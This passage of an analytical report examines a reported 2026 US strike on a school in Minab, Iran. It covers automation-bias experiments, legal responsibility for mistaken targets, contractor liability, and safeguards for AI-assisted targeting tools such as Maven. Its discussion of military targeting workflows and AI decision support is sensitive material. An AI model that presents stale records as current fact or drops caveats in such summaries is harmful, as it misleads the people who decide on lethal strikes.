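The aircraft experiments described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. In the full sample, the better description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. It mattered mainly to participants who already trusted AI, while those with below-average trust largely ignored it. The cadets responded much more strongly. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent otherwise, counting AI and human advisers together. The matched public made almost no distinction, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The summary tables in the same paper show overall rates of change about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more reliable than the levels.)

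The advice was right about half the time under either label, so cadets who gave more weight to the "tested" adviser gained nothing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the labels were informative. This suggests that in targeting, a careful reader who adjusts to a confidence rating may be misled more than a colleague who ignores it, if nobody has checked the rating against outcomes.

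The evidence on time pressure is fairly weak. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a hidden feature, and they always came after the easier ones. The increase could be due to haste, the hidden feature or tiredness. Horowitz and Kahn did not try to isolate the effect of time pressure, because they thought earlier research had already established it.

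Explanations do not reliably help either. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. In the invented Barracks 4 example, a tool might explain its label by pointing to a two-storey block, a paved yard and a position inside a naval compound. These details are all true, but they also fit the school. A reviewer who confirms them may feel that she has checked the label itself.

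This matters particularly for language models, which can produce reasons as easily as conclusions. The AI in the aircraft experiments gave only an identification, without reasons, so the results are a poor guide to how an analyst would react to a well-written paragraph. The findings on explanations are probably more relevant.

Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which pilots still showed the bias. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow the software. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

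These results bear on the complaint by CNN's sources that young analysts trust AI too readily. The results for radiologists support that complaint when the advice is wrong. The results for pilots suggest that senior reviewers may have a different weakness, since someone who has used a dependable system for years has had longer to lose the habit of looking for what it misses. Neither group was reviewing targets, and two studies can't establish a general rule about age or rank.

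### From the laboratory to a target folder

Most participants in these experiments were civilians, and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in their course. People might check more carefully if a mistake could kill a child, and a military lawyer has professional reasons to be careful that a student doesn't. But it's hard to count on this, because the radiologists and pilots also make errors in jobs where errors are serious.

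The rate of wrong answers differs more. Half the recommendations in the aircraft experiments were wrong, and the flight aid failed on 12 events in 100. If only one target record in 100 is stale, a reviewer can work for days without meeting an error. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests she would be less watchful than the students were.

A reviewer who approves an outdated barracks entry may never learn of the error, particularly if the strike is cancelled or the building turns out to be empty. The aircraft experiments, by contrast, gave feedback in the practice rounds, and a student in the simulator could check the gauges at any time. Distrust of algorithms grows when people see them fail, so errors that nobody discovers can't produce it. After a notorious case like Minab, however, staff may dismiss the tool's good warnings along with its bad ones.

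Time limits also vary too much for a simple comparison. Ten seconds is close to the minute that Patriot crews had, and to the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer described for Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of such rapid reviews are probably wrong. A planned strike on a fixed site allows minutes or days, so a reviewer who doesn't look at the evidence is more likely to see no reason to than to lack the time.

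Overreliance may also stem from how an organization works rather than from individual psychology. If a command's procedures require staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants, a person who does so is following orders, and Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting error to senior leaders rather than to automation bias. Testing one volunteer at a computer cannot show what happens when a lawyer assumes that an imagery analyst has checked the building and the analyst assumes that the software has.

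The finding on omission errors most closely matches the reported expectations of Maven at Minab. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors, because participants who received no advice also had no chance to change their answer. The flight simulator experiment could, and students in it missed far more when they expected a machine to alert them, even after they were warned that it sometimes wouldn't. But the students only had to glance at another part of the screen, while a reviewer at Centcom would have had to leave the folder and search for a school that wasn't mentioned in it. None of these experiments measured how often people search like that when a tool has raised no alarm.

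## Who is responsible

After a mistaken strike, a state may owe reparation, a court may convict someone, a commander may discipline a subordinate, and the victims may sue a company. Each has its own test, so the state can be liable for a mistake even if no one is guilty of a crime.

### The duty to check

The basic rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 52, if attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a school, house or other normally civilian building for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not.

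Neither the US nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law. The US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, which it understands as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Its position on targets whose status is in doubt has changed. The 2015 first edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

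Neither version of the presumption would do much to protect Barracks 4, the hypothetical barracks that became a school. The 2014 entry is information indicating a military objective. Article 52's presumption applies only in case of doubt, and reviewers who all feel sure, as they reportedly did at Minab, have none. The duty to verify is more useful here because it applies even when reviewers are sure.

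If a web search and a look at a public map take five minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours, or one long working day for ten people. A command that had several days could hardly call this infeasible. The US could reply that it needed surprise to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. This is a legitimate military consideration and may justify striking the Iranian navy on the first day, but it does not justify keeping a building on the list that nobody had time to check.

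### What a reasonable commander could have known

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person in the same position would have done with the information available then, not by what investigators found out later. This standard owes much to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly thought Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948, but convicted him of others, because the danger had looked real to him.

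Later judges held the person who makes the mistake to a stricter standard. In a 2003 case about the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

At Minab, responsibility would depend largely on what information counts as available. The 2019 remark was in a tool that commanders apparently never saw, so it probably doesn't count against any of them personally. The school's website was open to anyone. A commander could say that he had no reason to look for a school at a naval base, and a critic could answer that verification is meant to catch such surprises. The critic seems to have the better argument, since this was a fixed site that had been on file for years, a search would have taken little effort, and nobody could undo the strike.

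A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 air war for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor thought that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. It added that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. This would help Centcom if Minab was the only such error among more than 1,000 targets, but less so if commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date records, as CNN's sources alleged.

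General warnings like these are hard to handle under the law. A commander who knows that one record in 100 is out of date, but not which one, can be 99 per cent sure of each building, which many people would call verified. She can also be fairly sure that a list of 1,000 contains several mistakes. Article 57 covers each target and doesn't specify what she must do about errors in the list as a whole. A sensible reading is that she must now check more, starting with the oldest records.

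### From the analyst to the commander

The imagery analyst controls what she writes and where she files it, but she can't know which of thousands of sites someone will want to bomb seven years later. She is responsible for writing an accurate note and, where procedures allow it, requesting a change to the official entry. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst in 2019 made such a request. Either way, it would be unreasonable to put most of the blame on her, since she noticed the change and others apparently didn't.

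The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the target database, although other organisations are responsible for many of its records. The agency can't know what is in every building, but it can know how old the entries are and which systems have no link to the database, and it learned from a 2020 audit that the database did not meet current needs. It has a duty to tell its users plainly about these weaknesses and to maintain the database within its budget. Failures of this kind build up over years, under several directors, and courts are badly suited to dealing with them.

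Operators of a system like Maven choose the filters and read the screen, but how much they can know depends on what the screen lets them open. They are responsible for making some effort to understand what the software checks and what it does not, but they can hardly find this out on their own if neither their command nor the vendor explains it.

A legal adviser applies the law to facts that other people supply. If the folder includes the date, she can see that the newest picture is seven years old, and she can ask what anyone has done to check the site since. Without an answer, her advice applies only to the building as it was when somebody last looked. She cannot stop the strike, and her duty ends once she has clearly told the commander what information is missing.

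Commanders control most of what went wrong at Minab, apart from the record itself. Depending on rank, they can shorten the list, ask for the optional vetting, bring in the civilian-harm team and decide how far to rely on software. To run a campaign, they have to rely on their staff for most facts, but that reliance has to be reasonable. Relying reasonably on an inference tool requires knowing whether anyone has tested it for the job. A commander who counts on software to catch stale records should be able to identify who told her that it does.

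(Lawyers also use "command responsibility" for something narrower, a superior's guilt for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It requires a crime by a subordinate, so it fits poorly if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. The duty to verify applies to the commander directly.)

### When a mistake is a crime

War crimes generally require more than carelessness. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent. For example, someone who believes she is attacking a barracks doesn't intend to attack a school. Additional Protocol I limits its gravest category to acts committed "wilfully", which the Yugoslav tribunal took to include recklessness but not mere negligence.

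Suppose two commanders approve a strike on Barracks 4. The first doesn't notice that the picture in the folder is from 2014, so he has been negligent. The second has read a memo saying that half the records for this coast are unreliable, but signs anyway because the deadline is tonight. He may well have been reckless, because he knew of the risk and took it.

People who rely too much on a tool usually don't see the risk they are taking, and the more completely they trust it, the harder it is to show that they took the risk knowingly. A commander who had doubts about Maven and went ahead would therefore be easier to convict than one who had no doubts.

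The committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal reached a similar result on the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It recommended against an investigation because someone else had given the aircrew the wrong target and senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. If a prosecutor applied this reasoning to Minab, nearly everyone involved after the target came out of the database would have a defence.

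The UN fact-finding mission took a harder line in September 2026, concluding that the American failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the resulting finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the 18-page report is not legally binding.

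"Indiscriminate" is also a slightly odd word for this strike. It normally describes an attack that isn't aimed at a particular military target, such as the shelling of a whole town, but the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It presumably reasoned that attackers who have done too little to find out what a building is can't claim to have aimed at a military objective. This view of the law is defensible, but a defence lawyer would contest it.

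White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly did not address the argument, replying instead that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Another senior official told Bloomberg that the US "does not target civilians". That may be true of everyone involved, but it does not address the mission's complaint, which was about verification rather than intent.

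A trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC) is unlikely. Neither country has joined the court, and the US could veto a referral by the Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory, and Sputnik reports that an Iranian vice president said Tehran is considering taking the case there. Accepting jurisdiction would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution.

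American military law makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because a court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for neglect, even if they never intended to harm civilians. The military can also reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial, as it did after Kunduz. There is no public sign of either in the Minab case.

### What the state owes

The state has fewer excuses than any of its employees. The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, treat the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the US has ratified, makes a warring state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. A commander can say that the 2019 remark was in another agency's system, but this is a much weaker excuse for the US as a whole, which ran both systems and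 could have linked them. The US also can't transfer its duty to verify to a software company.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilian objects. If it doesn't, the US would owe nothing for attacking a school that it had investigated properly and still mistaken for a barracks. But the mistake has to be reasonable, so this defence depends on what Centcom did to check the target.

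Whether a state pays depends mostly on politics. Iran took the US to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability. Iran's claim relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship, which the US has since ended, so it is not obvious how Iran could bring a similar case today.

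Families of the Minab victims have sued in Tehran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that the court says it can award damages against the US government, the president and Israeli leaders, and that none of them appeared. States are normally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do. This immunity makes a Tehran judgment hard to enforce elsewhere and is an obstacle to the suits Iran says it has begun in the US and Europe.

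According to enrolment records that the families' lawyers presented at the Tehran hearing, the school opened in September 2015 and had 403 pupils and 36 staff at the time of the attack. The records are evidence from one side in a friendly court, but they might still be useful. If they are genuine, the school had been open for more than three years when the American analyst made her remark.

### Suing the manufacturer

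Victims have little chance of winning a suit against the government in American courts either. Congress allows people to sue the US for many kinds of negligence, but it has kept the government's immunity for the military's combatant activities in wartime and for claims that arise abroad. The companies are the remaining potential defendants.

In *Koohi v. United States*, relatives of the passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system, which they said was defective. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. It reasoned that soldiers in an authorised action owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they use force against, even if they have picked the wrong target, and that allowing suits against manufacturers would impose the same duty. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Aegis was badly designed.

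*Koohi* built on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The company could not obey both the contract and a state law that demanded the opposite, so the Court held that the state law did not apply. It set three conditions for this defence: the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the equipment's dangers.

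Lower courts later expanded this into a much broader protection for contractors in war zones. The Supreme Court narrowed it on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram, an American airbase in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company, and made his bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull in the blast, sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and two lower courts threw the case out because it arose in a war zone.

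The Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor that did what the government told it to do, while Fluor had allegedly ignored its instructions. State law gives way only if the suit challenges something that can reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision. Thomas repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling power. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still fulfil the contract.

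No court seems to have applied this to targeting software. The likely results depend on facts about Maven that are not public.

| What happened (hypothetical) | Likely effect on a suit |
|---|---|
| The military specified a display without age warnings, and the vendor built it as ordered after disclosing the danger | *Boyle* blocks it |
| The military bought a standard product and never mentioned stale records | *Boyle* doesn't generally block it |
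| The contract required a check for stale records and the vendor didn't deliver one | Closest to *Hencely*, so it can probably proceed |
| The software did what the contract required, and the families object to the choice of target | It challenges a military decision, so a court probably blocks it |

Whether *Koohi* is still good law is unclear. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) names the District of Columbia and Third Circuits as examples of appeals courts whose tests no longer hold, but *Koohi* came from the Ninth. Hencely was also an American soldier whom the U.S. military had not meant to attack, whereas the families in *Koohi* had lost relatives to an American missile. A suit over Minab would resemble theirs. To overcome *Koohi*, the lawyers would have to separate a fault in the software from the decision to fire,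 which is hard in practice.

Even a suit that survives this stage could easily fail. The company could argue that the Pentagon is an expert buyer that knew the limits of what it bought. The families would have to prove that a warning on the screen would have changed the outcome, and the logs that could prove it are presumably classified. They might also have to argue the case under Iranian law. Hencely has not won his case yet, and he started with an Army report that blamed the company, whereas the Minab families have only newspaper articles.

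The three dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, worried that Fluor would blame the military in its defense, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A vendor in a Minab suit would probably do the same. That would be a real burden on the armed forces, but it is also the most likely way for outsiders to learn what the tool showed its users. Congress could still give contractors broader protection, as it did for those that tested atomic weapons.

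### Palantir's statement

A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company is responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", the Los Angeles Times reported. The spokesperson added that there is no evidence that the software was at fault at Minab.

The company is probably right that the government is responsible for the data. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. This makes sense, because a software company cannot find out for itself what the navy is doing in an Iranian town. But if the software displays a merged marker that hides a record's date, the fault is in the design, even though the record came from the government.

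The claim about identifying deficiencies may be a correct reading of the contract, but it is harder to test because the contract isn't public. Palantir has reportedly since built a function to "re-review underlying intelligence" and flag what human reviewers missed, so the job was technically possible within a few months and the company was willing to do it. This doesn't prove that Palantir had to do it before February. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix things.

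There is no public evidence for or against Palantir's statement. The inquiry report and Maven's logs would be the obvious places to find some, but neither has been released.

Nobody has explained publicly why some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and responsibility depends largely on the reason. If a Palantir salesperson or trainer had told them it would, the company would share the blame, whatever the contract provided. If the command's own training had said so, the command would be mainly at fault. If users had simply assumed it because the screen showed no warnings, they would bear part of the responsibility, as would everyone who could have told them otherwise.

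Palantir may have been well placed to notice the misunderstanding. Several former senior military officials now work for the company, and some of them have high-level clearances and work at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their role is to keep the software running. If they heard planners talk as though Maven checked the age of records, not correcting them would have been a serious failing. The public record doesn't show that they heard this.

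No one has published a brochure, training slide or email that promises such a check, either. Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians became public only in November, so it can't explain what planners believed in February. It is reasonable to ask whether the company misled its users, but the question remains unanswered for now.

### The supplier of an embedded model

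A company like Anthropic, whose model runs inside somebody else's product, is one step further from targeting decisions than the product's maker. It controls how the model behaves and the terms on which it sells access. It can learn from its own tests how often the model drops a caveat or answers when it should abstain, but it probably can't see what a classified system sends the model or what happens to the answer. Its main responsibilities are to report those error rates honestly and to refuse to sell the model for jobs it does badly.

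The model supplier's responsibility may be only a hypothetical question in the Minab case. AI Incident Database's *Palantir* entry notes that Maven was reportedly integrated with Claude, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot of this kind apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. If a model did summarise the folder and stated an old entry as a current fact, the supplier would share responsibility for that statement. It would be less responsible for the strike, because a summary that repeated the old entry accurately could have led to the same decision.

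### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think software can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so neither has the control that fair blame requires. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer can say that the weapon has changed since he built it, the commander can say that she could not foresee its choice, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

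This argument requires that a machine chose the target, and on the available accounts Maven did not choose the school by itself. People approved the target, and the wrong label came from a record that a person had written. At Minab, many people each had some reason to think that somebody else had checked. Their excuses are each partly convincing: the analyst left a note, the database staff waited for a formal request, the planner expected an alert, and the lawyer relied on the planner.

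Several philosophers argue that armies can already assign responsibility through rank. *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (Marcus Schulzke, 2013) would divide it among a weapon's creators and the military and civilian superiors who set the conditions for its use. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Johannes Himmelreich, 2019) goes further and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Since they decide whether and where to deploy the weapon, they don't need to predict its every act.

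These replies are convincing for a decision-support system. Whoever decided on more than 1,000 targets in a few days, without a civilian-harm review of the one in Minab, could foresee that some records would get too little attention, and did not need to foresee the Minab strike itself to be answerable for it. The replies are less helpful about what consequences should follow. A commander can be answerable in the philosophers' sense and still face no prosecution, because nobody can prove recklessness, and no lawsuit, because the government has immunity.

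Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on whichever human is closest to an automated system when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. That part protects the driver, but the operator takes the blame and so protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots got much of the blame, although years of dependable automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

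Elish claims that operators' share of the blame tends to exceed their share of the control, though not that they are always innocent. At Minab the nearest humans would be the reviewers in the last 48 hours, who could have opened a public map but had no say over the deadline or the state of the database. So far nobody has publicly singled them out. Headlines have mostly blamed the AI, which helps everyone in uniform avoid blame, and the administration has blamed no American. Elish's claim will be easier to judge if the Pentagon announces punishments.

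Making commanders answerable for the whole arrangement would guard against both problems, but it shouldn't excuse everyone else. A reviewer who approved a target despite having ten minutes to check it and a photograph showing a playground would still have made his own mistake.

### Since the strike

The first demands came from Geneva, where the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike in late March. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) for the debate described the "visceral horror" of the bombing. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ, 2026) told the council that the strike must be investigated as a potential war crime.

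The argument in Washington has mostly been about the unreleased inquiry. In June, senators sought to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, according to the Associated Press's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to disclose the findings within a week, Stewart and Ali reported. The administration did not release them by that deadline.

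President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was "willing to live" with whatever the investigation found, and by July was suggesting that images of the attack might be AI-generated, as The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the 'Most Transparent' Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026) recounts.

In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, went further than the Democrats' letter and introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. The article of impeachment on Minab, quoted by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, accuses Hegseth of dismantling the protections against civilian harm and removing the most senior military lawyers before the strike. This puts responsibility well above Centcom, with the person who decided how many people would be there to check. The resolution is one member's accusation, and it doesn't establish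 that those lawyers or the missing team would have caught the error.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff not to expect the report's release before the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the US should acknowledge and fix its mistakes. In early December there was still no report.

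The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also includes language to force a release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days start only when the Pentagon declares the inquiry finished, and officials have described it as nearly complete for months. Giving the report to the committee also would not make it public.

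One case in an American court includes a father from Minab who lost a daughter in the school. He and seven other Iranians joined a suit by the National Iranian American Council in November, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court*. They want a federal court to declare that Trump had no authority to start the war without Congress. The plaintiffs say the court can decide this without a trial because the relevant facts are not in dispute. If they are right, the case will not require testimony about how the school came to be on the list.

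## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Safeguards against wrong targets can apply to the record, the tool's answer, the reviewer or the surrounding institution. No published trial seems to have tested any of these safeguards on real target folders. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, forensic work and online experiments, where researchers can count errors but the decisions don't involve selecting military targets.

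### Dates, expiry and linked systems

The simplest remedy for a stale record is to show when somebody last observed the target. If a building is labelled "barracks", the screen would show that date next to the label, rather than the date somebody last edited the entry. The date takes a second to read, but it may not change what people do. Centcom's staff reportedly had alerts about old intelligence in their target-development platform, and commanders disregarded them. One of CNN's sources said, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

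An expiry date is a stronger safeguard because it removes a target from the list when its intelligence gets too old and allows it back only after a new check. American rules already provide for this, and each command sets its own age limits. The strength of the safeguard depends on whether the software blocks an expired target or only displays a note.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar comparison from a hospital trial. The trial tested an alert that nearly blocked orders combining a blood thinner with an antibiotic that makes it dangerous. Clinicians who saw the alert dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent under the hospital's standard practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

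Hard expiry would have a similar drawback, since some real missile sites would drop off the list at a bad moment. A commander could keep the power to restore them one at a time, with a name and a reason for each. This would be intentionally slower than dismissing all the alerts together.

Expiry would also correct a bias in how analysts spend their time. Aydogan reports that before the Iran war, analysts refreshed their information on mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later. This order is sensible in any single week, because a missile launcher can move overnight, but if analysts follow it for ten years, a fixed site such as a barracks goes unchecked.

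Linking systems is meant to catch corrections that somebody has already recorded in the wrong place, such as the 2019 remark about Minab. Most of the evidence for it comes from failures where systems were not linked. The main difficulty is deciding which text is right when two systems disagree. A simpler version leaves the official entry unchanged and adds a line such as "one unresolved remark, 2019", so that a planner at least knows to open the remark.

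### Answers that a reader can check

Provenance is meant to show readers when a summary rests on little evidence. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. When the model supplied sources, people relied less on its wrong answers.

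A source helps only if it supports the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines did not fully support the sentence they were attached to. Current systems are probably better, but someone still has to open the links and check them. At one minute per link and three links per target, 1,000 targets take 50 hours. If a record is out of date, this check provides its date and original source, which may raise doubt about the record but won't show that the target is a school.

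An inference tool can be set to abstain when its confidence is low instead of guessing, and the share of cases it leaves unanswered can be measured. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let an image classifier decline the pictures on which its confidence was lowest. They could hold its error rate to 2 per cent on the pictures it answered, but it answered only about 60 per cent of the total. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five. At a similar rate, a tool given a list of 1,000 targets would send about 400 back to analysts.

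That method also misses stale records, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a sharp picture of a barracks even if the picture is from 2014. A simple rule would do better. If nobody has observed the building within a set period, the tool reports what the building was on the date it was last observed and does not state what it is now. This requires a reliable observation date, but no advance in language models.

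Keeping "not checked" apart from "none found" addresses the empty result, including the alarm that never sounds. For Barracks 4, the invented barracks that became a school, the display might read:

| Check for a school | Result |
|---|---|
| Target database, category search | None found |
| Free text and analysts' remarks | Not checked |
| Public maps and school registers | Not checked |
| New satellite image | None since 2014 |

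With only the top row on screen, a planner could easily think that the tool had looked for schools. The full table takes a few seconds longer to read. There seems to be no trial of such a display, though it directly addresses the reported belief at Centcom that Maven would flag old information. But if nearly every target is marked "not checked", people will stop noticing the label. A command would have to act on it, either by running the check or by refusing some targets without it.

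### Looking before reading the label

A reviewer who opens a folder marked "barracks" tends to see a barracks. One remedy is to give her a new image without the label and ask her to identify the building before she sees the database entry.

A fingerprint study suggests that context can change even experts' judgments. Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called it a match (*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, 2006). Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, but each examiner judged the same prints both times.

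Having people answer before they see a tool's answer doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down, which is encouraging for commands that must decide quickly. But if a reviewer identifies a building as a school and the database lists it as a barracks, the case should go to another person automatically, whether or not the reviewer asks for help.

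Most of the extra work would be collecting images and handling referrals. Looking at 1,000 buildings takes 50 hours at three minutes each, if the images have already been collected. Reviewers would also mistake some real barracks for schools or flats, and each of these would have to be referred for a further look.

A related safeguard is a prompt that forces users to check the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, without eliminating it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a vendor who refines a product based on user ratings may well remove its most effective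 safeguards.

General warnings and extra people appear to help less. In a later flight experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both kinds about as often as people working alone, which counts against the idea that a second signature is a safeguard. The results also suggest that a useful prompt would require a specific check. An analyst can answer "Have you considered civilian objects?" by ticking a box, whereas "enter the date of the newest image and one source outside this folder that confirms the building's use" requires a check the analyst might otherwise omit.

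Even a good prompt, such as a checklist, can become a formality. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals in several countries introduced a surgical safety checklist (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). When hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists under a provincial policy, the rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014). Both studies compared death rates before and after adoption, so other changes may have affected the results. Still, a checklist plausibly works better when staff believe in it than when they treat it as paperwork.

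Rare errors need an additional safeguard, because people often miss things they seldom see. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images like those from a luggage scanner missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). Airports respond by adding fictional weapons to the images screeners see. A military command could similarly give reviewers records of known schools falsely labelled as military sites, to keep them alert and measure how many false labels they catch. It would need to keep these records on a separate training list, because one that slipped into the real target list could get somebody killed.

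### Vetting and civilian-harm staff

Mandatory vetting would stop a commander from skipping the review of a target's intelligence. It might have helped in Belgrade, where outside agencies, by mistake, never reviewed the target. But no published statistic shows how often vetting finds errors, and agencies that consult the same old record can all agree on a wrong target. Mandatory vetting would therefore need to include new information about the building, such as a recent image.

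Mandatory vetting would also be slow. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have intelligence older than the age limit. At the expedited pace of 48 hours per batch of 20, ten teams working in parallel would need six days to vet them. That is too long for an operation ordered with a few days' notice, but the vetting is feasible if the command refreshes its list in peacetime. Limiting the mandate to old records of sites near civilians would cut the work further, if the command knows which sites those are.

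The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm called for mapping the civilian presence around a target and studying the risks before an attack. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training. At its height the programme had about 200 people, including about 30 at the centre, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which draws on ProPublica's reporting.

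The administration then removed about 90 per cent of the programme and left most commands with at most one adviser. Centcom later refilled a few of the posts it had cut. A Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre.

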